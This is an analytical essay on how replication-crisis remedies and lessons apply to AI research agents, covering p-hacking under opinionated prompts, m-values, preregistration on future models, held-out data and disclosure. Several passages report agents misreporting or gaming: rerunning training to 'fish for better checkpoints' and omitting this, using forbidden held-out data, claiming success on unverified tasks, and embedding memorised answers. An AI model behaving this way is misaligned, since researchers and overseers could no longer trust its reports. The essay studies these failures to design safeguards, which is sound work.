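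## Which remedies from the replication crisis carry over to AI agents?

A result chosen from many attempts can mislead even when every attempt was sound, and this is the lesson of the replication crisis that applies most directly to AI agents. Scientists have tried to prevent this by fixing the analysis in advance, having journals accept studies before the results exist, testing findings on fresh data and disclosing every analysis. These remedies can all help with agents but need changing, mainly because an agent can try a hundred analyses in 15 minutes.

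### One result chosen from many

Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University became famous for its studies of eating, which reported, for example, that larger plates make people overeat and that cartoon stickers make children eat more apples. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) recount in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that investigators found the lab had often sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted 18 of its papers, and Wansink resigned.

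Wansink seems to have regarded trying many analyses of the same data as hard work. In a 2016 blog post, he praised a visiting student who had turned data from a failed study at a pizza buffet into several papers. In emails that BuzzFeed News later published, he had suggested that she look separately at men, women, lunch customers, dinner customers, people eating alone and people sitting near the buffet. Any one of these comparisons could have been a reasonable study, but readers couldn't tell how many others the lab had tried.

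If there is no real effect, the chance that at least one of k independent tests is significant at the 5 percent level is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

If no real effect exists, a researcher who runs independent tests on 14 subgroups at the 5 percent significance level has a 51 percent chance of at least one false positive. With 100 tests, the chance is 99.4 percent.

Analyses of the same dataset are not independent, however. Removing two unusual people from a sample of 500 hardly changes the result, so the analyses with and without them will usually either both be significant or both not be. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore normally lower than the formula gives, though still above 5 percent. But if chance makes one analysis significant, it will probably make several similar ones significant too, and a researcher may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

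An agent may run this kind of search in response to an innocent question. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code data on the behaviour of 100 people and asking for interesting patterns. The agent tested every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). If the dataset had ten variables, there would be 45 pairs, and 45 independent tests would have a 58 percent chance of producing at least one p-value that low by luck (1 − 0.981⁴⁵). The agent did mention that it had tried all the pairs, but anyone who copied the finding into a paper without that detail would be doing what Wansink's lab did.

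### What a stated opinion does to an agent's analysis

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call the many defensible choices in an analysis a "garden of forking paths". In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested which of these choices agents make when their instructions include an opinion.

They chose four disputed questions: the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, short paragraphs that assigned the agent a belief. Every prompt also told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for p-hacking or for a particular result. Twenty agents received each persona, for 160 runs in total. Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical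 models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 as its finding.

On the immigration question, the agents can be compared with people because 42 research teams had already analysed the same survey data. Each team estimated how much support for the welfare state changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 points on average. Those of agents with the corresponding personas differed by 2.0 points, or 72 percent of the human gap. The gap in statistical significance was far larger for the agents, whose Z statistics (an effect divided by its standard error) differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

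Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposing personas still reported effects that differed by an average of 0.8 points. Since all the agents had the same shuffled data, the gap must have come from their choices.

In the logs, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as the agents decided what to try next, and grew again when each one selected its final model. In one pair of runs, both agents found a small negative link between immigration and support for welfare, and each responded in a way that could appear in a respectable paper. The agent with the anti-immigration persona treated the link as consistent evidence, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them.

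The choice of measure mattered most. Analyses that counted the immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative results, while those that counted new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration persona counted new arrivals more often.

Most of the reports passed review. GPT-5.4, a model from a different company, found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 (86 percent), and the gaps described above come only from those 137. People with doctoral-level training in statistics rated 40 of the analyses, and 31 (78 percent) got a pass from at least two of their three reviewers. These reviewers agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact human pass rate is uncertain. Both GPT-5.4 and the human reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication, but not a list of the other 99.

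Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Someone who wanted a particular conclusion could therefore buy 20 runs, with 2,000 fitted models to choose from, for about $34.

### The m-value

A p-value can't reveal this kind of selection, because it takes the analysis as given and measures how surprising the result would be across new samples of data. Miao and colleagues propose a companion, the m-value (short for multiverse value). It takes the data as given and measures how unusual the result is among the analyses that researchers could reasonably have run. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an acceptable analysis drawn at random, then

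m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t).

Miao and colleagues estimated these probabilities by having agents generate the analyses, a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they pooled 60 runs with anti-immigration, pro-immigration and neutral personas and kept the 4,392 analyses that passed review. The collection cost about $100.

One human analysis had found a strong negative effect, with a Z statistic of −12.2 and a tiny p-value, so sampling luck probably didn't produce it. But its m-value was 0.03, meaning that only about 1.5 percent of the agents' analyses gave a result at least that negative. Most other reasonable analyses of the same data would therefore probably have found a weaker effect.

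For this question, the choice of analysis affected the results more than sampling error did. The middle 95 percent of the agents' results ranged from a significant negative effect (Z = −5.3) to a significant positive one (Z = 2.9). In effect sizes, that range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If the teams had picked their analyses at random from the same collection, 5 percent of the m-values would be below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5 percent. Among statistically significant analyses, it was 40 percent for the human teams and 16.7 percent for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. That is plausible, but about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents had not tried, and some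 of these could give extreme results without any selection.

An m-value also depends on which analyses the agents produce. If most of them use a poor measure and one careful team uses a better one, the team's correct result may get a small m-value. A large m-value shows only that a result is typical, and typical analyses can share a bias. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the collection with GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the human results kept nearly the same ranking. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of model, though models from different companies can have the same biases.

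### Do agents p-hack without encouragement?

Other research suggests that an opinion alone is not enough to bias agents' estimates substantially. According to Miao and colleagues, a 2026 study by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, found only modest shifts in agents' estimates under standard instructions or instructions that favoured a direction. The agents could be made to inflate their estimates as a p-hacker would, but only with an explicit jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Personas may have had a larger effect because agents in the persona experiment had to fit 100 models and choose one, which left plenty of room for selection.

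Thomas and colleagues make the stronger claim that AI scientist systems p-hack frequently and without human direction, citing both the same study and the tests by Luo and colleagues. The tests support this claim better, because the systems chose between experiments based on test scores without being asked to.

A prompt that signals a preferred answer can also change what an agent reports without changing its statistics. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*, a blog post about research on coding agents, describes an experiment in which wording that invited confirmation raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10 to 90 percent. The agent kept the same analysis but changed which results it reported. In another experiment Vaughan describes, a confirmatory prompt raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible findings from 62 to 74 percent but lowered it on non-reproducible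 ones from 90 to 60 percent. The prompt seems to have made Codex more likely to approve a finding whether or not it was sound.

Agents may also select favourable results when an honest search is failing. In its InnovationEval test, the research organisation Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to invent a better way of training language models. It compared their methods with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Fable's method brought no improvement. Sol's brought 15 percent of the published technique's improvement, after Owen and Bye adjusted for running time and excluded gains outside the task.

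Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look better by chance. Owen and Bye found statements in both transcripts acknowledging that this would inflate the scores, and Fable's transcript described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

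If the scores from such reruns follow a normal distribution and differ only by chance, the best of ten runs will typically beat the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, and the best of 100 by about 2.5. A reader who sees only the best run can mistake this gain for an improvement in the method.

InnovationEval covers one task, but *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) examined 119 runs on 12 tasks and also found that most claimed improvements were wrong. It concluded that only 16 to 29 percent of the improvements agents claimed were real. Selection may not explain all the false claims, since an agent can also claim an improvement because of a faulty comparison.

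### Preregistration

Preregistration is a public, dated commitment to hypotheses and an analysis before anyone can know the results. With a registered plan, Wansink's lab could still have examined every subgroup at the buffet, but readers could have seen which comparison the lab had intended to make.

The protection preregistration offers depends on the researcher not having seen the data. An agent often receives the data at the start, so it could fit 100 models, choose the best and then write a plan that presents that model as a prediction. A scientist working with an old survey could do the same, though more slowly.

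An operator can prevent this by withholding the data from the agent until the plan is on record and having the harness log when it releases the data. This works best with new data, because a model may already have learned the published findings from a well-known dataset during training. InnovationEval was meant to test whether agents could discover a particular technique, but two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised it.

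Even new data don't help much when a researcher uses a language model as the measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of texts. She can reword the prompt and rerun the model until the classifications support the conclusion she wants. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose committing to a model that nobody has released yet. The researcher uses current models to settle the procedure, then registers the prompts, settings and statistical tests, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model comes out, she runs the registered procedure on it.

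Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models from four companies and 11 set-ups with different prompts and settings. In one task, models looked for AI-written reviews among 100 from 2020, before public language models were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. No treatment occurred between them, so the second day should have been lower about half the time. A false result that reached a set threshold counted as a hack. The protocol blocked the hack if the same set-up failed to reach the threshold on the next model.

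| Task | True rate | Threshold for a hack | Hacks | Blocked on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding AI-written reviews | 0% | 3% | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Finding the lower-calorie day | 50% | 53% | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |

Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026. Seven hacks had worked on GPT-5.4, the last model before that date, but six of them failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model after it. Waiting for a new model would not have been enough without committing to a procedure, because four combinations of task and set-up that had been harmless on GPT-5.4 gave false results on Grok 4.20. A researcher free to search again would have found one.

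The low threshold makes the diary results harder to interpret. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would score at least 53 percent about 31 percent of the time. Across all the models, 44 of the 184 valid diary results (24 percent) reached that threshold. If success on one model did not predict success on the next, the protocol would block about 76 percent of the hacks, which is close to the 73 percent that it did block. Many of these hacks may therefore have been lucky results that a fresh set of diaries would also have exposed.

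The protocol is weaker against a bias that several models share. Of the 12 diary hacks that carried over, 10 came from two of the 11 set-ups. One gave the model worked examples, and the other restricted the words it could choose from. A researcher would do better by looking for hacks that worked on many models than by picking at random, but Thomas and colleagues found that the protocol still blocked at least 60 percent of hacks under two such strategies.

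The protocol's drawbacks are modest. In a separate test with real effects added to the diary data, measuring with the next model detected them about as often as measuring again with the same model. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model.

A dishonest operator could register many plans and report only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that the Open Science Framework, another registry, makes registrations public after a delay. These safeguards may be too weak for agents, which can easily write a hundred differently worded plans. Registries could also show how many plans each operator has filed.

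Committing to a future model also solves only part of the problem with research agents, because it suits studies in which a model labels or generates the data. If a future agent analyses an old survey, the operator can register its instructions, but the plan also has to specify the analysis. Otherwise the agent can still fit 100 statistical models and choose which one to report.

Preregistering an analysis does not make it a good one. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from how much anything besides the evidence influences the answer. It argues that work on p-hacking has implicitly assumed that researchers who publish in leading journals can find the truth but that pressure leads them astray. An AI agent may have the further problem of lacking that ability, in which case preregistration commits it to a bad analysis.

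### Registered Reports

In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the study begins and agrees to publish the results whatever they are, provided the authors follow the plan. The authors have much less to gain from a positive finding. In a 2021 study, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the Registered Reports. Selective reporting may not explain the whole gap, because many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies and authors may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt.

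The promise to accept any result is the most useful part of the format for agents. A developer could build it into training by having a grader approve a plan, then score the paper on whether the agent carried out the plan and reported the outcome accurately. In the earlier training example, a false report of success could earn at most 1 point. If an honest report of failure after a properly executed study also earned 1 point, lying could not score higher, even if the grader never detected it.

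That scoring depends on checking that the agent did the study. To avoid the gap in Claude Fable 5's completion checker, someone other than the agent would need to write the checker for Registered Reports, and the checker would need to take its list of runs from the approved plan.

Agents may also need permission to depart from a plan, for example when a software package no longer works. Human authors can ask the journal's editor. An agent's harness could pause the run, record the proposed change and hide all results until a person or a separate reviewing system approves the change. A plan for simulating eight alloys might let the agent switch solvers if the first one crashes, but not drop the alloys whose simulations crashed.

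Volume is a harder problem. At FARS's pace of about 74 papers a week, spending an hour reviewing each plan would keep nearly two people busy full-time, and the finished papers would still need checking. An operator could limit the work by letting agents explore freely and requiring an approved plan only for studies it intends to publish. It would then treat the exploratory results as ideas to test rather than as findings.

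### Held-out data

A simpler safeguard is to set part of the data aside, search the rest freely and test the best finding on the held-out part. Suppose an agent runs 100 independent tests on data with no real effects. It is almost certain to find something significant, but that finding has only a 5 percent chance of passing one fresh test. Each additional finding the agent tests on the held-out data weakens this protection. If it tests 14 and reports any that passes, the chance of a false positive rises to 51 percent.

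Held-out data need to be on a system that the agent can't reach, because some agents in *Into the Unknown* used such data despite instructions not to. The system needs to accept a fixed number of submissions and record each one, because even a bare score gives the agent information it can use to adjust its next attempt. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) cites research on molecules and materials in which agents had to freeze their chosen candidates before the held-out evaluation.

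Fresh data can also expose a program that contains answers instead of a method. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compared Codex and Claude Code on a task involving Quran recitation, with three runs each. Every Codex run scored better than every Claude Code run, but the Codex programs each contained 19 to 41 six-digit numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. Some of those numbers may have been legitimate constants, but any memorised answers would not help on recordings the agent hadn't seen.

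An agent can get a good held-out score by exploiting a loophole in the test, so the score is not always evidence of a good method. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 agents' solutions to AI research tasks, and only three counted as novel after a manual review. Agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to exploit a loophole than to produce a new method that held up. Someone therefore has to read the unusual solutions that score well.

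Held-out data also share the faults of the dataset they come from. If a survey measures immigration badly, both halves may support the same wrong conclusion. Data from another source would be a better test, although an agent that works only on a computer may be unable to collect them.

### Disclosure of every run

Scientists could let readers judge a result by reporting every analysis they tried, but they often keep no complete record. Shi and colleagues point out that agents usually keep one. Operators can publish this log with very little effort, and doing so would have revealed the reruns in InnovationEval.

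The disclosure has to cover every run in the project, including those the operator discarded. The company that hosts the model can best count them. It could issue a signed statement of how many runs an account has started on a dataset, though customers might object to the monitoring. An operator that runs an openly released model on its own computers could still hide runs.

The operator should also disclose the agent's full instructions. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, one paragraph of opinion in the instructions was enough to change the results, and nothing in the summary of the chosen analysis would have alerted a reviewer to it.

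Full disclosure can leave readers with too much material. Twenty runs of 100 models produce 2,000 results, which few people would read one by one. A specification curve plots all the estimates in order of size, so it can show on one page where the reported result falls. The m-value expresses that position as a single number.

If the data are available, reviewers can also estimate an m-value without the operator's logs by having their own agents generate a collection of analyses, which cost about $100 for the immigration question. A small m-value would give an editor good reason to ask how many other runs there had been, though it would not prove that the operator had selected the result.

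## Which lessons from the replication crisis mislead?

Scientists took general lessons from the replication crisis about when to believe a result, in addition to its remedies. Many of these lessons depend on facts about human research, for example that two laboratories rarely make the same mistake for the same reason. Six of the lessons can mislead people who apply them to AI agents, though part of each still holds.

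### Repeated findings can be trusted

In the best-known test of this lesson, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies (Nosek, Aarts and colleagues, 2015, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*). The 270 contributors used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review their plans, registered the plans publicly, collected new data and reported every result. If the published effects had been real and as large as claimed, about 89 of the repeats should have been significant, but only 35 were.

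When different researchers repeat a study with new participants and without the same pressure to find something positive, a lucky or selected result is unlikely to hold up. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, show that replication raises the share of positive findings that are true. Suppose scientists test 300 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their tests detect 80 percent of real effects and give false positives for 5 percent of the false hypotheses. They get 80 true positives and 10 false ones, so 89 percent of the positives are true. If they also require a second, independent positive result, 64 true findings and an average of 0.5 false ones remain, so more than 99 percent are true.

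Repeating a study can't catch every error, even when the researchers are human. Nosek and colleagues warn that if something other than the theory explains the original result, it may also explain the replication's result.

That warning applies much more strongly when the same model does both studies. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) gave 16 separate sessions of Claude Opus 5 a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can hold gas. Each agent had a week to find the one that would store the most methane. The agents searched in very different ways, but 15 of the 16 named the same entry, and their figures for its capacity differed by less than the simulation's uncertainty.

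The entry was faulty. The real crystal has negatively charged ions between its layers, but preparing the structure for the database had removed them along with the solvent, so the simulation counted the space they left as storage. Kim had required half the agents to rerun their best result from saved files before reporting it. All eight did so, and seven still named the faulty entry. The eighth had never examined that entry. At least ten agents recorded warning signs, such as an unusually low density, but took them as explanations for the high capacity.

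These agents reported their simulations accurately, so this was an error rather than misreporting, and human teams using the same database might have made it too. The agents also got much else right. An independent calculation covered 2,344 sound structures, and each of the nine best had appeared in at least one agent's report. But 15 agents named the faulty material and 11 named the best sound one, so anyone who judged by agreement would have trusted the wrong answer most.

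Agents can also agree because they remember or copy an answer. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) acknowledges that its agents had probably seen most of the papers they reanalysed during training, and that it had no test to distinguish recall from fresh analysis. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the spread of results. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, mostly because they imitated those reports. In trial runs without strict isolation, agents found and copied one another's files.

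*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how conformity can reinforce itself when agents work together. Each agent that moves towards the apparent consensus makes it look stronger to the next.

Repeating a study is still a good way to test whatever the repeat changes. Running the same agent again on the same data shows how much its answer varies by chance, and running it on new data shows whether the first sample was unusual. To find a fault in the model or the database, a researcher has to use a different model or database.

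### False positives are the main danger

Much of the concern about false positives goes back to *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005). Ioannidis also considers "reverse bias", which hides real effects, but thinks it is probably less common. That is reasonable for human research, because scientists seldom gain by hiding an effect. He also expected better technology to make measurement errors less of a problem.

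Language models can bring measurement error back. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when researchers use a model to label texts, for example to mark sentences in party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, labelled the texts with 18 models, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. They compared each conclusion with the one reached using human labels.

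| Source of labels | False positives | Real effects missed | Real effects reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2, smallest version | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The first column is a share of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference, and the other two are shares of the hypotheses for which human labels showed one. Someone who checks only for false positives would rate random labels best and would rate GPT-4o and the small Llama model equally, although Llama missed nearly twice as many real effects as GPT-4o.

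The same flexibility makes it easy to deliberately fake a difference or hide a real one. By choosing among at least 90 combinations of model and prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94 percent of the hypotheses without a real difference, and hide 98 percent of the real differences. With only the seven best models, both figures were still close to 70 percent.

Some remedies for false positives also make missed effects more common. Statistical corrections that combine a model's labels with a sample of human labels brought false positives down to about the usual 5 percent. But they raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with combining the labels without a correction.

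These error rates come from models much older than those that now run research agents. Baumann and colleagues also treated the human labels as correct, so two analyses counted as disagreeing even if their results fell just on opposite sides of the significance threshold. They report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The study tested models on labelling texts, not on writing papers, but an agent studying a large collection of texts may well do the labelling itself.

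A missed effect could be especially harmful in a chain of agents. If one agent reports that an idea doesn't work, the next will probably drop it, and it may never be looked at again.

False positives remain the greater worry when an agent claims a discovery. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to choose safeguards to suit their purpose, and say that missed effects may matter more in replication studies, for example. If an agent doing replications missed 32 percent of real effects, it would wrongly cast doubt on about a third of sound findings.

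### Published studies reveal the missing ones

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described the "file drawer problem", in which studies that find nothing stay unpublished. Many such studies probably exist. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites Fanelli's analysis of more than 4,600 papers, in which the share reporting positive results peaked at 88.6 percent in 2005.

Statisticians can use published results to infer what went unpublished. A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, so a gap on one side suggests that some were never published. A p-curve shows how the significant p-values are distributed between 0 and 0.05. If there is no real effect and no p-hacking, they are spread evenly, so 20 percent fall below 0.01. If there is a real effect and each study has an 80 percent chance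 of detecting it, about 74 percent fall below 0.01. A cluster just below 0.05 suggests p-hacking.

Both methods work best when scientists and journals select results by statistical significance. Luo and colleagues found that agents doing machine-learning research often select by test score instead. P-curve analysis needs p-values, so it can't be used on a paper that reports only a score.

Human researchers in the same fields also make unfair comparisons. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* also cites a review of 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations for fluids. Researchers claimed to beat standard methods in 93 percent of the articles, and 79 percent of those claims relied on a weak baseline. Neither a funnel plot nor a p-curve is designed to detect an unfair comparison.

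Invented data can produce a reassuring p-curve. If an agent generates a dataset with a strong effect built in, the p-values will be tiny, as they would be for a strong real effect.

Funnel plots can also mislead when many agents analyse one dataset, because the plot treats differences between studies mainly as sampling error. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all 150 agents had the same data. When they estimated the trend in trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares accounted for 95 percent of the variation in their results. A plot of those estimates would show two tight clusters, which would not indicate whether any studies were missing.

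The file-drawer problem of unreported results still applies to agents, but there is less need to guess how many results are missing. The logs may record the failed runs, so an auditor can count them, though the logs help little if nobody reads them.

Agents can also run the analyses that a study's researchers might have tried. In Gao and Xiao's proposed method, one agent lists the choices a published study left open, and another rejects the invalid options before seeing any results. A third agent runs every remaining combination, and a fourth reviews the work. Gao and Xiao applied this method to ten papers from the files of a management journal, producing 1,755 estimates. The estimates usually had the same direction as the published effect but often weren't statistically significant. In one paper, every valid analysis agreed with the published direction, but only 30 percent were significant.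 The result depends on which options the agents consider valid, and other agents might judge them differently.

Methods for detecting file-drawer bias are still worth using on the human studies that agents read. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that a literature that reports few failed experiments becomes a shared weakness when many laboratories use models that rely on it. An agent planning a study could use a funnel plot to check whether the published effect is probably too large.

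### Better career incentives lead to better conduct

Nosek and colleagues attribute part of the crisis to incentives that favour novelty over replication, and suggest adjusting funding, publication and awards. Ioannidis notes that some studies may exist only to qualify their authors for promotion or tenure. Changing incentives is a sensible place to start with people, because a scientist who doesn't need a positive result has less reason to invent one.

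An agent has no career, so reforms to career incentives can affect its reports only through its operator or developer. If a university stopped counting papers when deciding promotions, its scientists might run fewer agents and check more of the agents' output. But an agent with the same model, instructions and tools would misreport as often as before.

Kim's experiment suggests that agents respond narrowly to new rules, whereas reformers also hope the rules will make scientists more careful in general. Across five measures, the eight agents with enforced checks verified their work 19 times, compared with nine times for the other eight. Seven of the ten extra verifications were reruns that the rules required. On the other four measures, the totals were 11 and 8, a gap too small to mean much with so few agents.

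Building a check into the system can work better than asking the agent to be careful. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. Its claims matched the verified results only when the system imposed the verification. Someone has to decide to build such a check and accept fewer finished papers. Career incentives still matter for that decision, because a scientist whose promotion depends on the number of papers has a reason to leave the check out.

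### A good record earns trust

Scientists often give more weight to results from a colleague whose earlier work has held up, which makes some sense because people's habits tend to last. But the crisis showed that reputation can be a weak guide. Nosek and colleagues found little evidence that the original team's experience or expertise predicted whether a finding would replicate. The strength of the original evidence was a better predictor. About 63 percent of results with p-values below 0.001 replicated, compared with 18 percent of those above 0.04.

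An agent can build up a much longer record than a person. If auditors find no false reports among a scientist's 30 papers, her true rate of false reporting could still be as high as about 10 percent (the upper 95 percent confidence limit). If they find none among an agent's 3,000 reports, the limit is about 0.1 percent.

That limit applies only while the agent and its work stay the same, and outsiders may not know when the agent changes. The transcripts in Kim's study identify the model only by the alias "claude-opus-5", so Kim can't guarantee that every session used identical weights, and nobody can repeat the study on a fixed version. A scientist also changes over the years, but a different model can suddenly replace an agent under the same name.

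A model's record may not carry over to a new task either, as GPT-5.6 Sol's contrasting results in METR's coding tests and *Into the Unknown* suggest. A fix that works for one model can also fail for another. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI scientists that reach a correct answer but defend it with a wrong explanation, found this fault in 4 of 20 runs with its main model. A prompt that took the agent through five steps seemed to remove the fault, which appeared in none of five runs, compared with three of five under an open-ended prompt. When another model received the same steps, the fault appeared in both runs. There were too few runs to estimate how often the prompt works.

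The tests that produce a long record are also likely to differ from real research. Auditing 3,000 papers at the eight hours each assumed earlier would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. A developer can score thousands of short tasks with known answers much faster, but an agent that is honest about those tasks may still misreport a failed experiment.

A record is still useful if it includes the model version, the harness and the kind of task. After an update, the operator can rerun a sample of the old tests before relying on the new version.

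### Bias is a fixed rate per study

Ioannidis gave the crisis its best-known formula. It estimates the share of positive findings that are true:

share true = ([1 − β]R + uβR) / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR).

R is the prior odds, meaning the number of true hypotheses tested for each false one. α is the chance of a false positive without bias, and β is the chance of missing a real effect, so a study's power is 1 − β. Bias, u, is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but end up as positive findings because of poor design, selective reporting or manipulation.

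The earlier example of 300 hypotheses, 100 of them true, has prior odds of 0.5, a power of 0.8 and an α of 0.05. Without bias, the tests miss 20 real effects and correctly reject 190 false hypotheses. A bias of 0.1 turns 2 of the missed effects and 19 of the rejected hypotheses into positive findings.

| Bias (u) | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
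| 0 | 80 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 82 | 29 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 86 | 67 | 0.56 |

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree with Ioannidis that false claims are more common than many people suspect. But they consider his proof that most claims are false partly circular, because his model greatly weakens the evidence that any study can provide. Ioannidis replied that the share of true findings would probably be below half for most small or non-randomised research even without bias. He added that bias limits the benefit of better studies. If α and β both fall to zero, the share that is true rises only to R / (R + u), which is 0.63 when the bias is 0.3.

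Treating the bias rate u as fixed is a fair simplification for a field with many separate laboratories. Some laboratories are more careful than others, but their faults mostly arise independently, so the average changes slowly. Research agents may have no such stable average, because one update can change the bias of every study that uses the model. If an update raised u from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of reported findings that are true would fall from 74 to 56 percent across all those studies at once.

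Averaging over several versions of a model can hide the change. Suppose three versions each test 300 such hypotheses, two without bias and the third with a bias of 0.3. The average bias is 0.1, and the formula correctly gives 74 percent as the share of all their positive findings that are true. But the share is 89 percent for the two unbiased versions and 56 percent for the third, and a reader who doesn't know which version produced a paper can't tell which figure applies.

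Replication is also much less useful when studies share a bias. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and a second study on new data also gives a positive result. If the two studies' biases are independent, the share of positive findings that are true rises from 56 to 77 percent. If the same model does both studies and repeats its bias on the same hypotheses, the share stays at about 55 percent.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example with higher stakes. One AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that a newer agent is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). All ten papers come from the same weights and training, and their human reviewers may also share blind spots. Someone who treats the papers as independent evidence will therefore be too confident that scheming is unlikely.

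The formula can still help if u describes one model version in one harness on one kind of task. Auditors could estimate u from a sample of papers and measure it again after each update. Papers would need to name the exact version so that readers could tell which estimate applied.

### The case for the human analogy

The best argument for drawing on human experience is that agents analyse data much as humans do. The agents studied by Gao and Xiao disagreed because they made different choices, which researchers also make and can defend. Agents whose instructions contained opposing opinions reached different results on immigration, much as human teams with opposing opinions had. If agents make the same kinds of choices as humans, decades of experience with human bias should help auditors know where to look.

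Agents could also make it practical to repeat studies, which is the central lesson of the replication crisis. The human experiment that Gao and Xiao imitated involved 343 researchers and about 27 person-years of work. Their imitation cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) presents agents as a scalable answer to the crisis for research done on computers, and introduces 310 tasks, taken from 100 papers, in which an agent must reproduce a figure removed from the paper.

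The replication crisis provides a useful list of things to check in agents' research, but it doesn't show how useful each check is. The agents in the stock-market experiment explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had, and much of their disagreement came from differences between model families. A laboratory that used only one model would probably see even less disagreement. Its repeated runs might all support a result only because no agent had tried the analysis that would overturn it.

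Agents also make mistakes when they repeat a study. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark for replication in the social and behavioural sciences, found that agents were good at running and fixing code but much weaker at finding suitable data online. Some agents that produced results misread them or departed from the registered plan, which could lead to the wrong verdict on the original study.

Researchers could measure how far the analogy holds by having agents repeat the same studies as human teams and comparing their conclusions. The agents would have to finish before the human results were public, because a model could otherwise reproduce those results from its training data. The outcomes of the Open Science Collaboration's 100 replications, for example, may already be in that data.
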